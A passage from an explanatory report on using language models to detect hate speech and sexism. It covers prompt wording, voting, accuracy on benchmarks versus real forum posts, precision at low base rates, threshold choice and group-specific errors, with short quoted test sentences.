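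For sexism, the persona seems to matter less than the rest of the prompt. Alajmi and Pergola (2025), in *When in Doubt, Consult*, gave Llama-3.3-70B six roles, including a linguist, a psychologist, a victim of sexism and an ordinary person. They scored its verdicts with ICM, which is higher when the verdicts agree more with the human labels. With a basic prompt that included examples, the six roles scored between 0.41 and 0.47. Describing the roles in more detail changed each score by at most 0.04. After the researchers added definitions of sexism, more examples and guidelines based on earlier errors, all six roles scored between 0.57 and 0.60.

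The psychologist and ordinary-person roles scored 0.599 and 0.598, so a platform would gain almost no accuracy by choosing one over the other. The model may still have flagged different tweets in each role.

### Whether vague prompts are to blame

Some of this sensitivity may come from prompts that don't make clear what the model should do. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts that contained no instruction with ten that stated the task and the permitted labels. It tested six Llama models on film reviews, news topics and multiple-choice questions, but not on hate speech.

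Clear instructions often helped. For the basic version of Llama-3.1-8B, they raised average accuracy on film reviews from 69% to 85% and reduced the standard deviation between prompts from 7.3 to 4.3 points. On the multiple-choice questions, the standard deviation fell from 14.4 points to 0.6. But for the basic Llama-3.2-3B, instructions lowered average accuracy on film reviews and raised the standard deviation from 5.1 to 11.9 points. On news topics, they lowered accuracy for all three basic models.

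Adding examples to the prompt was a more reliable remedy. When Pecher and colleagues added two examples per label to the minimal prompts, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 improved from 85% to 95% on film reviews, and the standard deviation between prompts fell from 4.0 to 0.4 points. On ETHOS, however, GPT-3's recall on sexist comments depended heavily on which examples the prompt contained, so the choice of examples can also add variation.

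With minimal prompts, the label words often had probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, so the verdict depended on comparing two words that the model was very unlikely to produce. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. These classifiers did well even with minimal prompts, which suggests that the activations already contained much of the information needed for the answer and that most of the loss in accuracy occurred in the last layers.

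The self-diagnosis score has the same weakness because it uses only the ratio of "Yes" to "No". A moderator can check for the problem without labelled comments by adding the two probabilities. If the total is tiny, the prompt is probably poor. In Pecher and colleagues' tests, prompts that gave the label words a higher probability tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.76 for Llama-3.1 but only 0.34 for Llama-2.

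Vague wording can't explain all of the variation, because the verdicts still differed when Morbidoni and Sarra named the task and asked for a yes or no in every question.

### Whether newer models are steadier

There is some evidence that newer models are less sensitive to how a prompt is phrased. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) tested models on hateful memes with prompts in English and in the memes' own languages. The prompt's language barely affected Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the older InstructBLIP and CogVLM were extremely sensitive to it. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 paraphrased questions about protecting living beings and found no reliable shift in the choices of four models. However, the paraphrases were conservative, since they kept the options in their original order and two other models had to confirm that the meaning was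 the same.

However, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that larger models and instruction tuning raise average performance but leave much of the sensitivity to phrasing. In one study it covers, the standard deviation between prompts rose from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat to 0.156 for the 70-billion one, and the larger model's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. Llama-2 dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence about current models. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested whether more recent models, including Qwen 3 32B and Nemotron 3 Super 120B, give up a position when a user argues against it. Their behaviour was only moderately consistent across paraphrases.

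The spread in verdicts doesn't always shrink as models get larger. In Debevc and colleagues' hate speech test, the total standard deviation fell steadily from 0.43 for the smallest Gemma model to 0.23 for the largest, mostly because blur decreased. For Qwen, it was 0.37 for the smallest model and 0.38 for the largest, with no steady trend in between.

The best recent models are probably steadier than those of 2021 to 2023, especially when the paraphrases stay close to the original. But none of these studies tested paraphrased hate speech questions on the strongest models of late 2026. Steadiness on another task is only indirect evidence, so a platform would do better to measure how often rephrasing changes its own detector's verdicts.

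### A test for a particular detector

The moderators can first write five or so versions of their question that they all agree mean the same thing. A language model can suggest versions, but a person should check that none of them adds or drops a condition. The moderators then run every version on the same labelled comments, with the same model and settings, and report the range of accuracy and the share of comments on which the versions don't all agree. They should count unclear answers separately, because treating them as "No" would hide them.

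In an invented example, five versions judge 200 comments and their accuracies are 80%, 80.5%, 81%, 81.5% and 82%.

| Verdicts of the five versions | Comments |
|---|---|
| All right | 148 |
| All wrong | 28 |
| Mixed | 24 |

For 24 comments, or 12%, the moderators' choice of wording decides whether the platform flags them. Accuracy still varies by only two points, or four comments, because each version gets a different selection of the 24 right, between 12 and 16 of them. A report that gave only the range of accuracy would make the detector look almost unaffected by wording.

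The share of mixed comments can only grow as the moderators add versions, so it isn't comparable between a test with five versions and one with ten. The average number of comments on which two versions disagree is easier to compare. If the five verdicts split three to two on 20 of the mixed comments and four to one on the other four, two versions would disagree on about 14 comments on average. The clause that changed 15 verdicts at the start of this section would then have had hardly more effect than an ordinary rewording.

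If the temperature is above zero, the moderators should also run a single version of the prompt five times. If six comments, for example, get mixed verdicts, chance accounts for some of the 24 but probably not for most of them.

### What a majority vote can and can't repair

Since the moderators already have five verdicts for each comment, they could flag a comment whenever at least three are "Yes". An odd number of versions avoids ties. In the example, a vote that gets 18 of the 24 mixed comments right has an overall accuracy of 83%, one percentage point better than the best single version. Voting also makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary choice of words, but it takes five times as much computation as using a single version.

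Voting has brought similarly modest gains in practice. Morbidoni and Sarra combined four versions of their original question, with or without extra context and with one of two answer instructions. F1 on misogynistic posts was 0.53 for the vote and between 0.48 and 0.51 for the individual prompts. In Mu and colleagues' test of five labels, the vote reached 71.4% for GPT-3.5 and 73.6% for OpenAssistant-LLaMA, better than the average label but about two points worse than "hateful" alone. A moderator without labelled tweets couldn't have known that "hateful" was the best label, so the vote would still have been the safer choice.

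Voting can't correct an error that all the versions share. In the example, 28 comments stay wrong under any voting rule, so accuracy can't exceed 86%. GPT-3.5 misclassified 302 of Mu and colleagues' 3,380 tweets with each of the five labels. Some of those may not have been real errors, because the researchers found incorrect or controversial human labels among the unanimous errors in their datasets. A stricter rule, flagging a tweet only if all five labels led to a "yes", raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 75.1%. But this rule can't catch more offensive tweets than the label that catches the fewest on its own.

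Alajmi and Pergola replaced the vote with a debate. A small fine-tuned model classified the tweets it was confident about. For the rest, the six personas exchanged arguments and another model decided. This raised macro-F1 on one set of tweets from 82.6 to 83.9. The fine-tuned model had 3 billion parameters and the debating models had 70 billion, so the gain may have come more from the larger models than from the debate.

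A platform can also use mixed verdicts to choose which comments to send to a person. In the example, moderators who read the 24 mixed comments and judged them all correctly would bring accuracy to 86%. They would not see the 28 comments on which all five versions were wrong, because the verdicts on those comments were unanimous.

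## Checking accuracy before relying on the detector

Rewording a question shows how consistent a detector's verdicts are, but the moderators have to compare those verdicts with human labels to find comments that the detector misjudges under every wording. Current models do very well in this comparison on HateCheck but make many more errors on posts from real platforms.

### How accurate direct questions are now

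Accuracy on HateCheck gives a rough measure of progress. In autumn 2023, Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland asked three models "Is the following text hateful or not?" and requested a yes or no (*Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate*, 2024). GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 were both between 80% and 90% accurate. In September 2026, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* measured balanced accuracies of 0.966 for DeepSeek Flash, 0.965 for GLM-5.3-Flash, 0.959 for Hy4 Preview and 0.953 for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

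Whether a fine-tuned classifier would do better depends on its training data. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 650,000 examples merged from 36 English datasets. They call the result HIPPO. Over 17 tasks, HIPPO averaged 70.3, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, without any further training, averaged 55.3.

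Many of those tasks require more than a yes or no, such as naming the type of sexism or writing a polite version of a toxic comment. The gap is much smaller on the five tasks that consist of the basic yes-or-no question. The second column of scores comes from versions of HIPPO trained on the other datasets but not on the one in that row.

| Macro-F1 | GPT-5-mini, asked directly | HIPPO without this dataset | HIPPO | Best published system |
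|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny (AMI18) | 70.9 | 78.4 | 81.0 | 71.0 |
| Sexism (EDOS) | 73.0 | 76.0 | 83.7 | 88.4 |
| Hateful or offensive posts (HASOC19) | 72.7 | 70.3 | 76.7 | 79.5 |
| Hate against women or immigrants (HatEval19) | 66.8 | 52.5 | 56.8 | 70.8 |
| Offensive language (OffensEval20) | 89.7 | 88.8 | 92.8 | 92.0 |
| Average | 74.6 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 80.3 |

HIPPO scored about the same as the direct question when it was trained only on other people's datasets. It scored higher only when it had also trained on examples from the dataset it was tested on, which a single project had collected and labelled. A platform gets that advantage only if it labels its own posts. Even then, the advantage isn't guaranteed, since HIPPO trained on almost 9,000 HatEval19 tweets and still scored ten points below GPT-5-mini on that dataset. The comparison also puts the direct question at a slight disadvantage,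 because Edman and colleagues did not try to optimize the prompts, which contained no definitions.

Asking a language model directly is about as accurate as using a fine-tuned detector on text written by language models. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini label such texts as hateful or not and compared its labels with human ones. Its F1 was 0.865, against 0.864 for the best fine-tuned detector. GPT-5-mini called 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless.

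### What a HateCheck score leaves open

A score of 0.95 on HateCheck doesn't predict a similar score on forum comments. GPT-6 Sol scored about 30 points lower on the real comments in *Measuring Hate Speech* than on HateCheck. HateCheck's cases are single short statements with one clear answer, such as "Women are just so sickening". Real comments ramble, refer to a video or an earlier reply, and mix complaint with contempt. All four models in the September audit scored higher on HateCheck than at telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, which suggests that HateCheck has become an easy test.

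HateCheck has been public for years, so the models may also have been trained on its answers. Researchers call a benchmark contaminated when it, or something close to it, ends up in a model's training data. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, so developers can't reliably keep them out of later training data. Larger models also memorize more of their training data.

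Outsiders can rarely check whether a model has memorized the test posts. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) describes this as hardest for closed models, whose developers don't disclose the training data. Researchers can use statistical tests to look for signs of memorization, but these signs are often weak in modern models, so nobody outside the companies can say how much of a score of 0.95 comes from memory. Testing on newly labelled posts largely avoids this problem.

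### Sexism in Arabic YouTube comments

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) ran such a test in *What Majority Labels Hide*. Between June and August 2026 they collected 77,603 comments from 68 YouTube videos about subjects such as marriage, women's work and dress. Few of the comments were sexist, so they used a small Llama model to find likely candidates and sampled those more heavily. The final dataset has 6,731 comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the dialect labelled each comment, and the dataset keeps all three labels. Forty-two percent of the comments were labelled sexist by at least two of the three annotators.

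The prompt for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra began "Is the following Arabic comment sexist?" It then gave the annotators' definition, which covers comments that belittle or stereotype women, discriminate against them or excuse harming them. The model had to answer "Yes" or "No". For comparison, Bazaid and Zubiaga fine-tuned AraBERT and MARBERT, two small models that had learned Arabic largely from tweets. They tested all the models on the same 1,347 comments.

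| Detector | Labelled comments used | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, direct question | 0 | 0.776 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, with examples in the prompt | 24 | 0.799 |
| AraBERT, fine-tuned | 5,384 | 0.771 |
| MARBERT, fine-tuned | 5,384 | 0.759 |
| Simple word-based classifier | 5,384 | 0.702 |
| Best of four Arabic-centred language models | 24 | 0.692 |

Asking a language model directly worked as well as using a classifier trained on more than 5,000 local comments. With examples in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly better than AraBERT, but the difference was close to the smallest that a test of this size can detect, and it was not statistically significant under one way of combining the repeated runs. But four open language models built for Arabic did worse than a method that counts words.

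The models have similar scores but make different kinds of errors. With the direct question, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged 235 comments on average and missed only 65 sexist ones. The fine-tuned models' errors were split about evenly between false flags and misses. To explain the scores, Bazaid and Zubiaga sorted 245 errors by type.

GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 89 harmless comments, both with and without examples in its prompt, that neither fine-tuned model flagged. Of these, 35 were religious advice, mostly about modesty, such as one telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation and not a choice. Another 22 were neutral debate about gender roles, money or law. In one, the writer asked when a wife who works hard and studies will have time for her husband, and argued that someone should help her at home. GPT-5.6 Terra also caught 73 sexist comments that both fine-tuned models missed. The largest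 groups were generalizations within longer comments (21) and statements about women's proper role (20), such as one that a wife's duty is "obedience and raising the children". These comments contain no insults, and a model trained on a few thousand comments may depend on such obvious cues.

The definition explains only some of the over-flagging. When the researchers replaced it with one that covered sexism against anyone, false positives rose from 235 to 270, partly because GPT-5.6 Terra then flagged criticism of men. A fuller prompt might have helped, since the annotators' guidelines included examples of harmless comments that the prompt left out. But those guidelines didn't mention religious advice either, so the annotators had to decide for themselves, and all three considered 23 of the 35 religious comments harmless. Bazaid and Zubiaga can't tell whether the model is biased against religious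 content or draws the line differently from these annotators. Either way, a Saudi forum that relied on the detector would lose ordinary religious discussion.

### Why errors gather where people disagree

All three annotators agreed on 66% of the comments. On those, GPT-5.6 Terra and the fine-tuned models were wrong 9% to 23% of the time, depending on the model and dialect. On the rest, where the annotators split two to one, the models were wrong 30% to 45% of the time.

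Detectors make more errors on split comments partly because these comments are harder to judge, and partly because their labels are less reliable, since a single vote decides them. Suppose two thirds of a community would call a certain comment sexist. The majority of a panel of three people drawn at random from that community has a (2/3)³ + 3 × (2/3)² × (1/3), or 74%, chance of agreeing. A detector that always gave the community's majority view would therefore be marked wrong on 26% of such comments. Much of the error rate on split comments may come from unreliable labels.

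Carelessness probably explains little of the disagreement. Bazaid and Zubiaga hid 450 comments with obvious answers among the rest, and every annotator labelled at least 95% of them correctly. The annotators had different thresholds. One Moroccan annotator called about a third of the comments sexist, and another called more than half sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the two stricter Moroccan annotators on 83% to 85% of the test comments, but with the most lenient one on only 73%. Its measured accuracy therefore depends on which annotators the researchers recruit.

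A majority label hides this disagreement by treating a comment that one person in three found sexist the same as one that nobody objected to. Among the sorted errors, 19 comments made derogatory generalizations about women but had a majority label of "not sexist". For 14 of them, one of the three annotators had chosen "sexist", so a model that flagged those comments was marked wrong even though it matched one annotator's label. Those errors are much less worrying than flagging the comment about the hijab, on which the annotators were unanimous, but macro-F1 counts them equally.

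The model can't reliably identify which comments people would disagree about. Bazaid and Zubiaga also asked GPT-5.6 Terra how many of three Arabic-speaking annotators would answer "Yes". Its answers ranked disputed comments above undisputed ones with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.62, about the same as the simple word-based classifier.

### Precision when hate is rare

Of these test comments, 42% were sexist because the researchers had looked for sexism. On most platforms hateful posts are a tiny minority, so even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 95% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, as a HateCheck score of 0.95 suggests. If it reads 10,000 posts, of which 1% are hateful, it will flag 95 hateful posts and 495 harmless ones.

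| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Of the 590 flagged posts, 95 are hateful, a precision of 16%, or about five wrong flags for every right one. Catching the five hateful posts the detector missed would hardly raise precision. To reach 50%, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1% of the harmless posts.

Detection can be even harder on real platforms. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets, sampled to represent one day on Twitter in September 2022. Across eight languages, an average of 0.29% were hateful. At that rate, the detector in the table would have a precision of 5%.

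The researchers also tested GPT-5.1 on these tweets, giving it a detailed definition of hate speech and telling it not to count text that was merely offensive or profane. When it caught a large share of the hateful tweets, its precision was very low. Existing classifiers had the same problem. The best one for English, Perspective API's identity attack score, had an average precision of 0.11. Average precision summarizes precision over all thresholds, and 1 is perfect. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores from the best classifiers, 38% were offensive without attacking a protected group. HateCheck contains such cases, but on a real platform they far outnumber the hateful ones.

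The classifiers were more useful for ranking. Half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, although by a rough calculation only one in 22 of those high-scoring tweets was hateful. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that a system in which software ranks tweets and people make the decisions could prevent 80% of exposure to hateful English tweets for about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. They recorded only GPT-5.1's verdicts, not its probabilities, so it is unknown whether asking it directly would rank tweets as well.

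### Running the check

The moderators should begin by labelling posts from their own forum. Results from elsewhere are a poor substitute, even with the same question and model. With examples in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.837 on the Moroccan comments and 0.737 on the Egyptian ones. Neither the share of disputed comments nor the strength of the dialect explained most of the gap. The choice of annotators also matters. Bazaid and Zubiaga at first required only that annotators live in the right country, and got labels that differed markedly from the others. They then also required annotators to be nationals born there.

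A random sample is enough to estimate how many harmless posts the detector flags, but not how much hate it misses. If 1% of posts are hateful, 1,000 random posts contain about ten hateful ones. If the detector catches nine of those ten, its true recall could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The moderators need extra posts that are likely to be hateful, such as those that users have reported or that another detector scores highly. They should record what fraction of each group they sampled so they can weight the results to match the forum's normal mix. They should also set aside part of the sample for the final accuracy measurement, because accuracy measured on the same posts they used to choose the wording and the threshold will be too high.

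At least three people should label each post, and the moderators should keep every label. They can then report error rates separately for unanimous and split posts. They should fix errors on unanimous posts first. If many posts are split, the forum's rules are probably unclear, and a better model won't fix that.

The moderators then choose a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is. They can decide how many wrongly flagged posts would be as harmful as one missed hateful post, and use that number to add up the total harm at each threshold. The table shows these totals for a hypothetical detector and 10,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful.

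| Threshold | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | Cost if a miss counts as 1 | Cost if a miss counts as 10 | Cost if a miss counts as 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 495 | 500 | 545 | 745 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 150 | 170 | 350 | 1,150 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 20 | 70 | 520 | 2,520 |

The best threshold is 0.95 if both errors are equally bad, 0.80 if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.50 if it is fifty times as bad. For perfectly calibrated scores, the best threshold is 1 / (1 + m), where m is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, so a miss that is ten times as bad gives a threshold of 0.09. The table gives 0.80 because this detector's scores are far too high, as those of real detectors often are. Counting errors on labelled posts works whether or not the scores are calibrated.

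Sometimes the goal is to learn how much hate a forum contains, for example to see whether a new rule has reduced it. The share of flagged posts is a bad estimate. In the earlier example the detector flagged 5.9% of posts, although only 1% were hateful. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, deal with the same problem in safety tests that use a language model as the judge. They estimate the judge's error rates on a small set of human labels and use this relation:

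share flagged = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true share

TPR, the true positive rate, is another name for recall, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless posts that the detector flags. Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the example, this is (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 1%, which is right.

The correction is very sensitive to the false positive rate when hate is rare. If that rate were really 5.5% but the moderators had measured 5%, they would report about one and a half times as much hate as there was. With 1,000 labelled harmless posts, the margin of error for a false positive rate of 5% is about 1.4 percentage points, which gives a margin of 1.5 points on an estimate that 1% of posts are hateful. Labelling 1,000 random posts and counting the hateful ones gives a margin of only 0.6 points. At these error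 rates, the correction is more precise than counting only when more than about 6% of posts are hateful. Feng and colleagues similarly find that their test beats one based on human labels alone only if the judge is good enough.

The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same on the labelled sample as on the whole forum. The moderators should therefore measure these rates again whenever the topics change or the company behind the model updates it.

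### When fine-tuning is the better choice

Fine-tuning helps most when a platform has thousands of its own labelled posts and rules that rarely change. In the study of 142,658 comments described earlier, a basic classifier trained on comments from the same source clearly outperformed the zero-shot model. The advantage grows when the labels are specialized. GPT-5-mini scored 41.9 at identifying the type of sexism in a post, while HIPPO scored 71.2. HIPPO was trained on examples of how annotators applied those categories, whereas GPT-5-mini was given only the category names. A fine-tuned model also learns its annotators' habits and mistakes, which raises its score on a test that the same people labelled but doesn't make it a better moderator.

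The computation required is modest. Edman and colleagues trained HIPPO in about a day on a single high-end graphics processor. A version with 0.6 billion parameters was useless, partly because it often failed to answer "yes" or "no", and one with 32 billion took four days to train and scored only slightly better than the one-day version. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) describes compact fine-tuned classifiers as the realistic option for deployment, even though they lose accuracy on datasets other than the one they were trained on. That loss is a reason to prefer asking a language model directly for a new forum, or for one that often revises its rules. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's test, labelling over 5,000 comments would have given a platform no improvement in macro-F1 over asking GPT-5.6 Terra directly.

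A platform that can afford both GPT-5.6 Terra and a fine-tuned model could use them together, since their errors differ. On 197 of the 1,347 Arabic test comments, GPT-5.6 Terra gave the same answer with and without examples, and both fine-tuned models gave the opposite answer. People reviewing those 197 comments, about 15% of the total, could correct 100 of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors and 97 of the fine-tuned models'. They would not see the 48 comments that all the models got wrong.

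## Errors that depend on which group the text names

A detector can have high overall accuracy and still miss far more hate against one group than against others. Hy4 Preview was one of the four models that scored above 0.95 on HateCheck in September 2026. It labelled "Women are just so sickening" non-hateful, but flagged the same sentence when it named any of six other groups. Such errors barely lower an overall score, so finding them takes a separate test.

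### Why raw error rates mislead

Comparing error rates between labelled posts that mention different groups mixes the effect of the group with the effect of the wording, because people attack different groups in different words. For example, suppose a detector catches 95% of open insults and 60% of veiled ones, whoever the target is. It would still miss a larger share of the insults against groups that are more often insulted in veiled terms.

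| | Open insults caught | Veiled insults caught | All insults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 76 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 88% |
| Group B | 19 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 67% |

The detector treats the two groups identically, yet its recall differs by 21 percentage points because group B receives more veiled insults.

Real comparisons also mix the effect of the group with the effect of the writing style. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors*, found accuracy 12% lower on texts about immigrants, but they noted that hate against immigrants has "a distinct style", so the figure doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the group itself.

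Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, found much larger gaps when they ran moderation models on sentences from the web. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 22% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 30% of those that mentioned women and 19% of those that mentioned men. For Central Americans, it flagged 96%, compared with 26% for people from other regions. But the researchers had selected only sentences that at least one simpler filter had already flagged. A list of sexual terms matched 99% of the sentences about Central Americans, so many of them were probably sexual regardless of the region they mentioned. Two annotators who read a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 91% of what the moderation models flagged. Over-flagging was therefore common, but this result doesn't show how much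 of it the group names caused.

### Swapping the group and keeping the sentence

An identity-swap test changes only the group that a sentence names. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) set out an early formal version, in which a classifier's output should stay the same when one identity term replaces another. The test works only if the swap doesn't change the correct answer. A harmless comment about "black power" may well become toxic if the phrase is changed to "white power", and a detector that changes its label in that case is probably right.

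HateCheck suits this test because Röttger and colleagues made most of its cases by inserting group names into templates. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song used the 421 templates that exist in identical form for all seven HateCheck groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these, 325 are hateful and 96 are not. They left out 132 others that exist only for some groups, mainly because they contain slurs. They prompted each model, at temperature zero, to label a text "hateful" or "non-hateful" and to give its confidence and a brief reason.

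For each group, they calculated the excess error:

excess error = Σ (error for this group − average error for the other groups) / number of templates

Each error counts as 1 and each correct verdict as 0. These values are summed over all the templates, separately for hateful and non-hateful ones. An invented example with three groups and four hateful templates illustrates the calculation.

| Template | Women | Muslims | Immigrants | Difference for women |
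|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | missed | caught | caught | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 2 | missed | caught | missed | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 3 | caught | caught | caught | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 4 | missed | missed | missed | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The differences add up to 1.5, and dividing by the four templates gives an excess error of 0.375, or 37.5 percentage points. Template 4 contributes nothing because the detector missed it for every group. The groups' excess errors always add up to zero (here, immigrants have 0 and Muslims −37.5 points), so a large excess for one group makes the others look slightly better than average.

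### Missed hatred of women

| | Hy4 Preview | DeepSeek Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | MiniMax M3.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful templates whose verdict depended on the group | 10.5% | 6.2% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| Hateful statements about women missed, out of 325 | 30 | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| Excess misses for women, in percentage points | 8.3 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Hy4 missed 30 statements about women, and its excess implies an average of about three misses for each other group. The 95% confidence interval for its excess of misses about women runs from 5.4 to 11.2 points, and DeepSeek's runs from 2.3 to 6.6. GLM's excess is also statistically distinguishable from zero, although it rests on six sentences, but MiniMax's is not. Immigrants were the only other group with a clear excess of misses, at 2.9 points for Hy4.

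Gaps of this size hardly affect the overall score. If Hy4 had caught hateful statements about women as often as those about other groups, its balanced accuracy on HateCheck would have risen by about half a point. MiniMax had the smallest gap but also the lowest balanced accuracy of the four models. The gap matters more to someone who uses the detector to compare how much hate each group receives. On these templates, Hy4 caught 91% of the hateful statements about women and 99% of those about the other groups, so it would make hatred of women look rarer than it is.

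The problem is older than these models. Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on a set of labelled tweets, and it correctly judged only 35% of the template cases about women, compared with 69% to 74% for each other group. When they trained the same model on different tweets, it did worst on disabled people, which suggests that the training data caused the problem. Wang and Song, who call the problem structural, report that GPT-3.5 was also weak on text about women in tests by Kumarage and colleagues. MiniMax's result suggests that developers can avoid the problem, but the study doesn't identify what MiniMax did differently.

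Many of the missed statements were blunt. Of Hy4's 32 misses about women in all of HateCheck, eight were open expressions of dislike, such as "I really can't stand women like you", and nine were hateful statements with altered spelling. Hy4 tended to miss both the plain and the altered version of a sentence, so the errors are systematic. The 30 missed templates are therefore not independent failures, and the confidence intervals, which treat templates as independent, are probably somewhat too narrow.

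Some of the misses are debatable. In "I really am just going to murder that woman", the word "woman" may just be the ordinary way to refer to someone, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the trait. Readers are therefore likely to infer different motives from the two versions, even though HateCheck labels both hateful. "These women" could likewise mean a few particular people. "Women are just so sickening" is about women in general, so neither argument applies to it.

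It is harder to tell how often this happens in real posts. *Beyond Binary Moderation* (2025) describes sexist remarks that GPT-4o missed on GitHub, a code-sharing site, including "another high school girl" and "added Mean Girls". These remarks have no obvious equivalent about Muslims or immigrants, so swapping the group can't show whether the model would have caught one. GPT-5.6 Terra made the opposite error when asked whether Arabic comments were sexist, flagging too many. Asking about sexism by name might therefore catch some sexist remarks that a question about hate speech misses, but Wang and Song did not test this.

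### Why listing sex in the definition did not close the gap

The models might not have treated women as a protected group. Wang and Song checked this by adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. That definition covers abuse of a protected group, or of its members "for being a part of that group", and lists sex and gender identity as protected characteristics.

Hy4's excess misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, while GLM's hardly changed. Both drops could be due to chance, but their intervals also include improvements of up to about four points. The definition may therefore have helped a little, though a gap remained in all three models.

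A likely explanation is that the models could already identify the characteristics on the list. Hy4 described one sentence it missed as "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". The disputed point was whether the sentence attacked women as a group, and a list of characteristics doesn't settle that. Even with the definition in the prompt, DeepSeek didn't flag the sentence about murdering "that woman". Its reason, in wording taken from the definition, was that the speaker was not targeting her "for being a member of a protected group".

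The definition also made Hy4 worse at detecting hate against immigrants. The definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and with it Hy4 missed 13 statements about immigrants that it had caught without it. Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, too large a change to attribute to chance. Its stated reason was that "immigrants are not listed among the protected groups in the provided definition". HateCheck classifies immigrants under national origin, so these verdicts count as errors, but they are a defensible reading of the definition. A moderator could remove the ambiguity by adding "immigration status" to the list.

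Wang and Song conclude that models follow exclusions strictly but resist inclusions. Their evidence is one model's reaction to one omission. Part of the asymmetry also follows logically from the definition, under which abuse of an unlisted group can't be hate speech, while abuse of someone from a listed group must still meet the other condition. A better test of whether instructions can close the gap would be a clause that addressed that condition directly, for example by stating that contempt for "women like you" counts as an attack on women.

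### What a stated reason can show

For each missed statement about women, Wang and Song compared the model's reason with the reasons it gave for the same sentence about other groups. They searched the reasons with fixed patterns for two kinds of wording. The first denied that the text targeted a group, or described the text as personal or aimed at an individual. The second referred to a protected group or characteristic.

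Hy4 missed 30 templates. In 22 of them, it denied that the sentence about women was an attack or treated the attack as personal, but cited protected status in at least one of its explanations for the same sentence about another group. The same contrast appeared in nine of DeepSeek's 16 missed templates and four of GLM's six. For example, DeepSeek described "I have so much disdain for these women" as personal disdain without a protected target, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech against a protected group.

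These reasons don't necessarily reflect the computation that produced the verdicts. The prompt listed the label before the reason, so a model that answered in that order generated its explanation after the label was fixed. Explanations for opposite labels were then bound to differ. Once a model has labelled "I really can't stand women like you" non-hateful, the most natural justification is "this is personal".

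Other labels suggest that the models were not following their stated rule that a text aimed at an individual is harmless. All four labelled "She should be killed" and "You are human garbage" hateful, although both are aimed at an individual and name no group, which is why HateCheck labels them non-hateful.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, had even less success with explanations. They asked models why harmless comments were toxic and got stock phrases. GPT's explanation for "Can you read?" was that the writer probably meant to belittle someone's intelligence. The prompt assumed that the comment was toxic, which probably made the explanations less useful. The researchers learned more by putting topic cues before the comments and measuring how the false positive rate changed.

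A stated reason is therefore most useful as a hypothesis to test. Hy4's reason about immigrants is fairly well supported, because the misses it explains appeared when the researchers added a list without immigrants. To test the reason about "women like you", a moderator could change the phrase to "all women" and see whether the verdict changes. The reasons also matter when a platform shows them to reviewers, who may accept "personal dislike" and approve the comment.

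### Whether naming a minority triggers a flag

An older concern than missed hate is the opposite error, in which a detector flags harmless text merely because it mentions a minority. An early toxicity classifier trained on Wikipedia discussions gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared unusually often in the toxic comments it was trained on, and *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018) showed that such imbalances can cause this bias.

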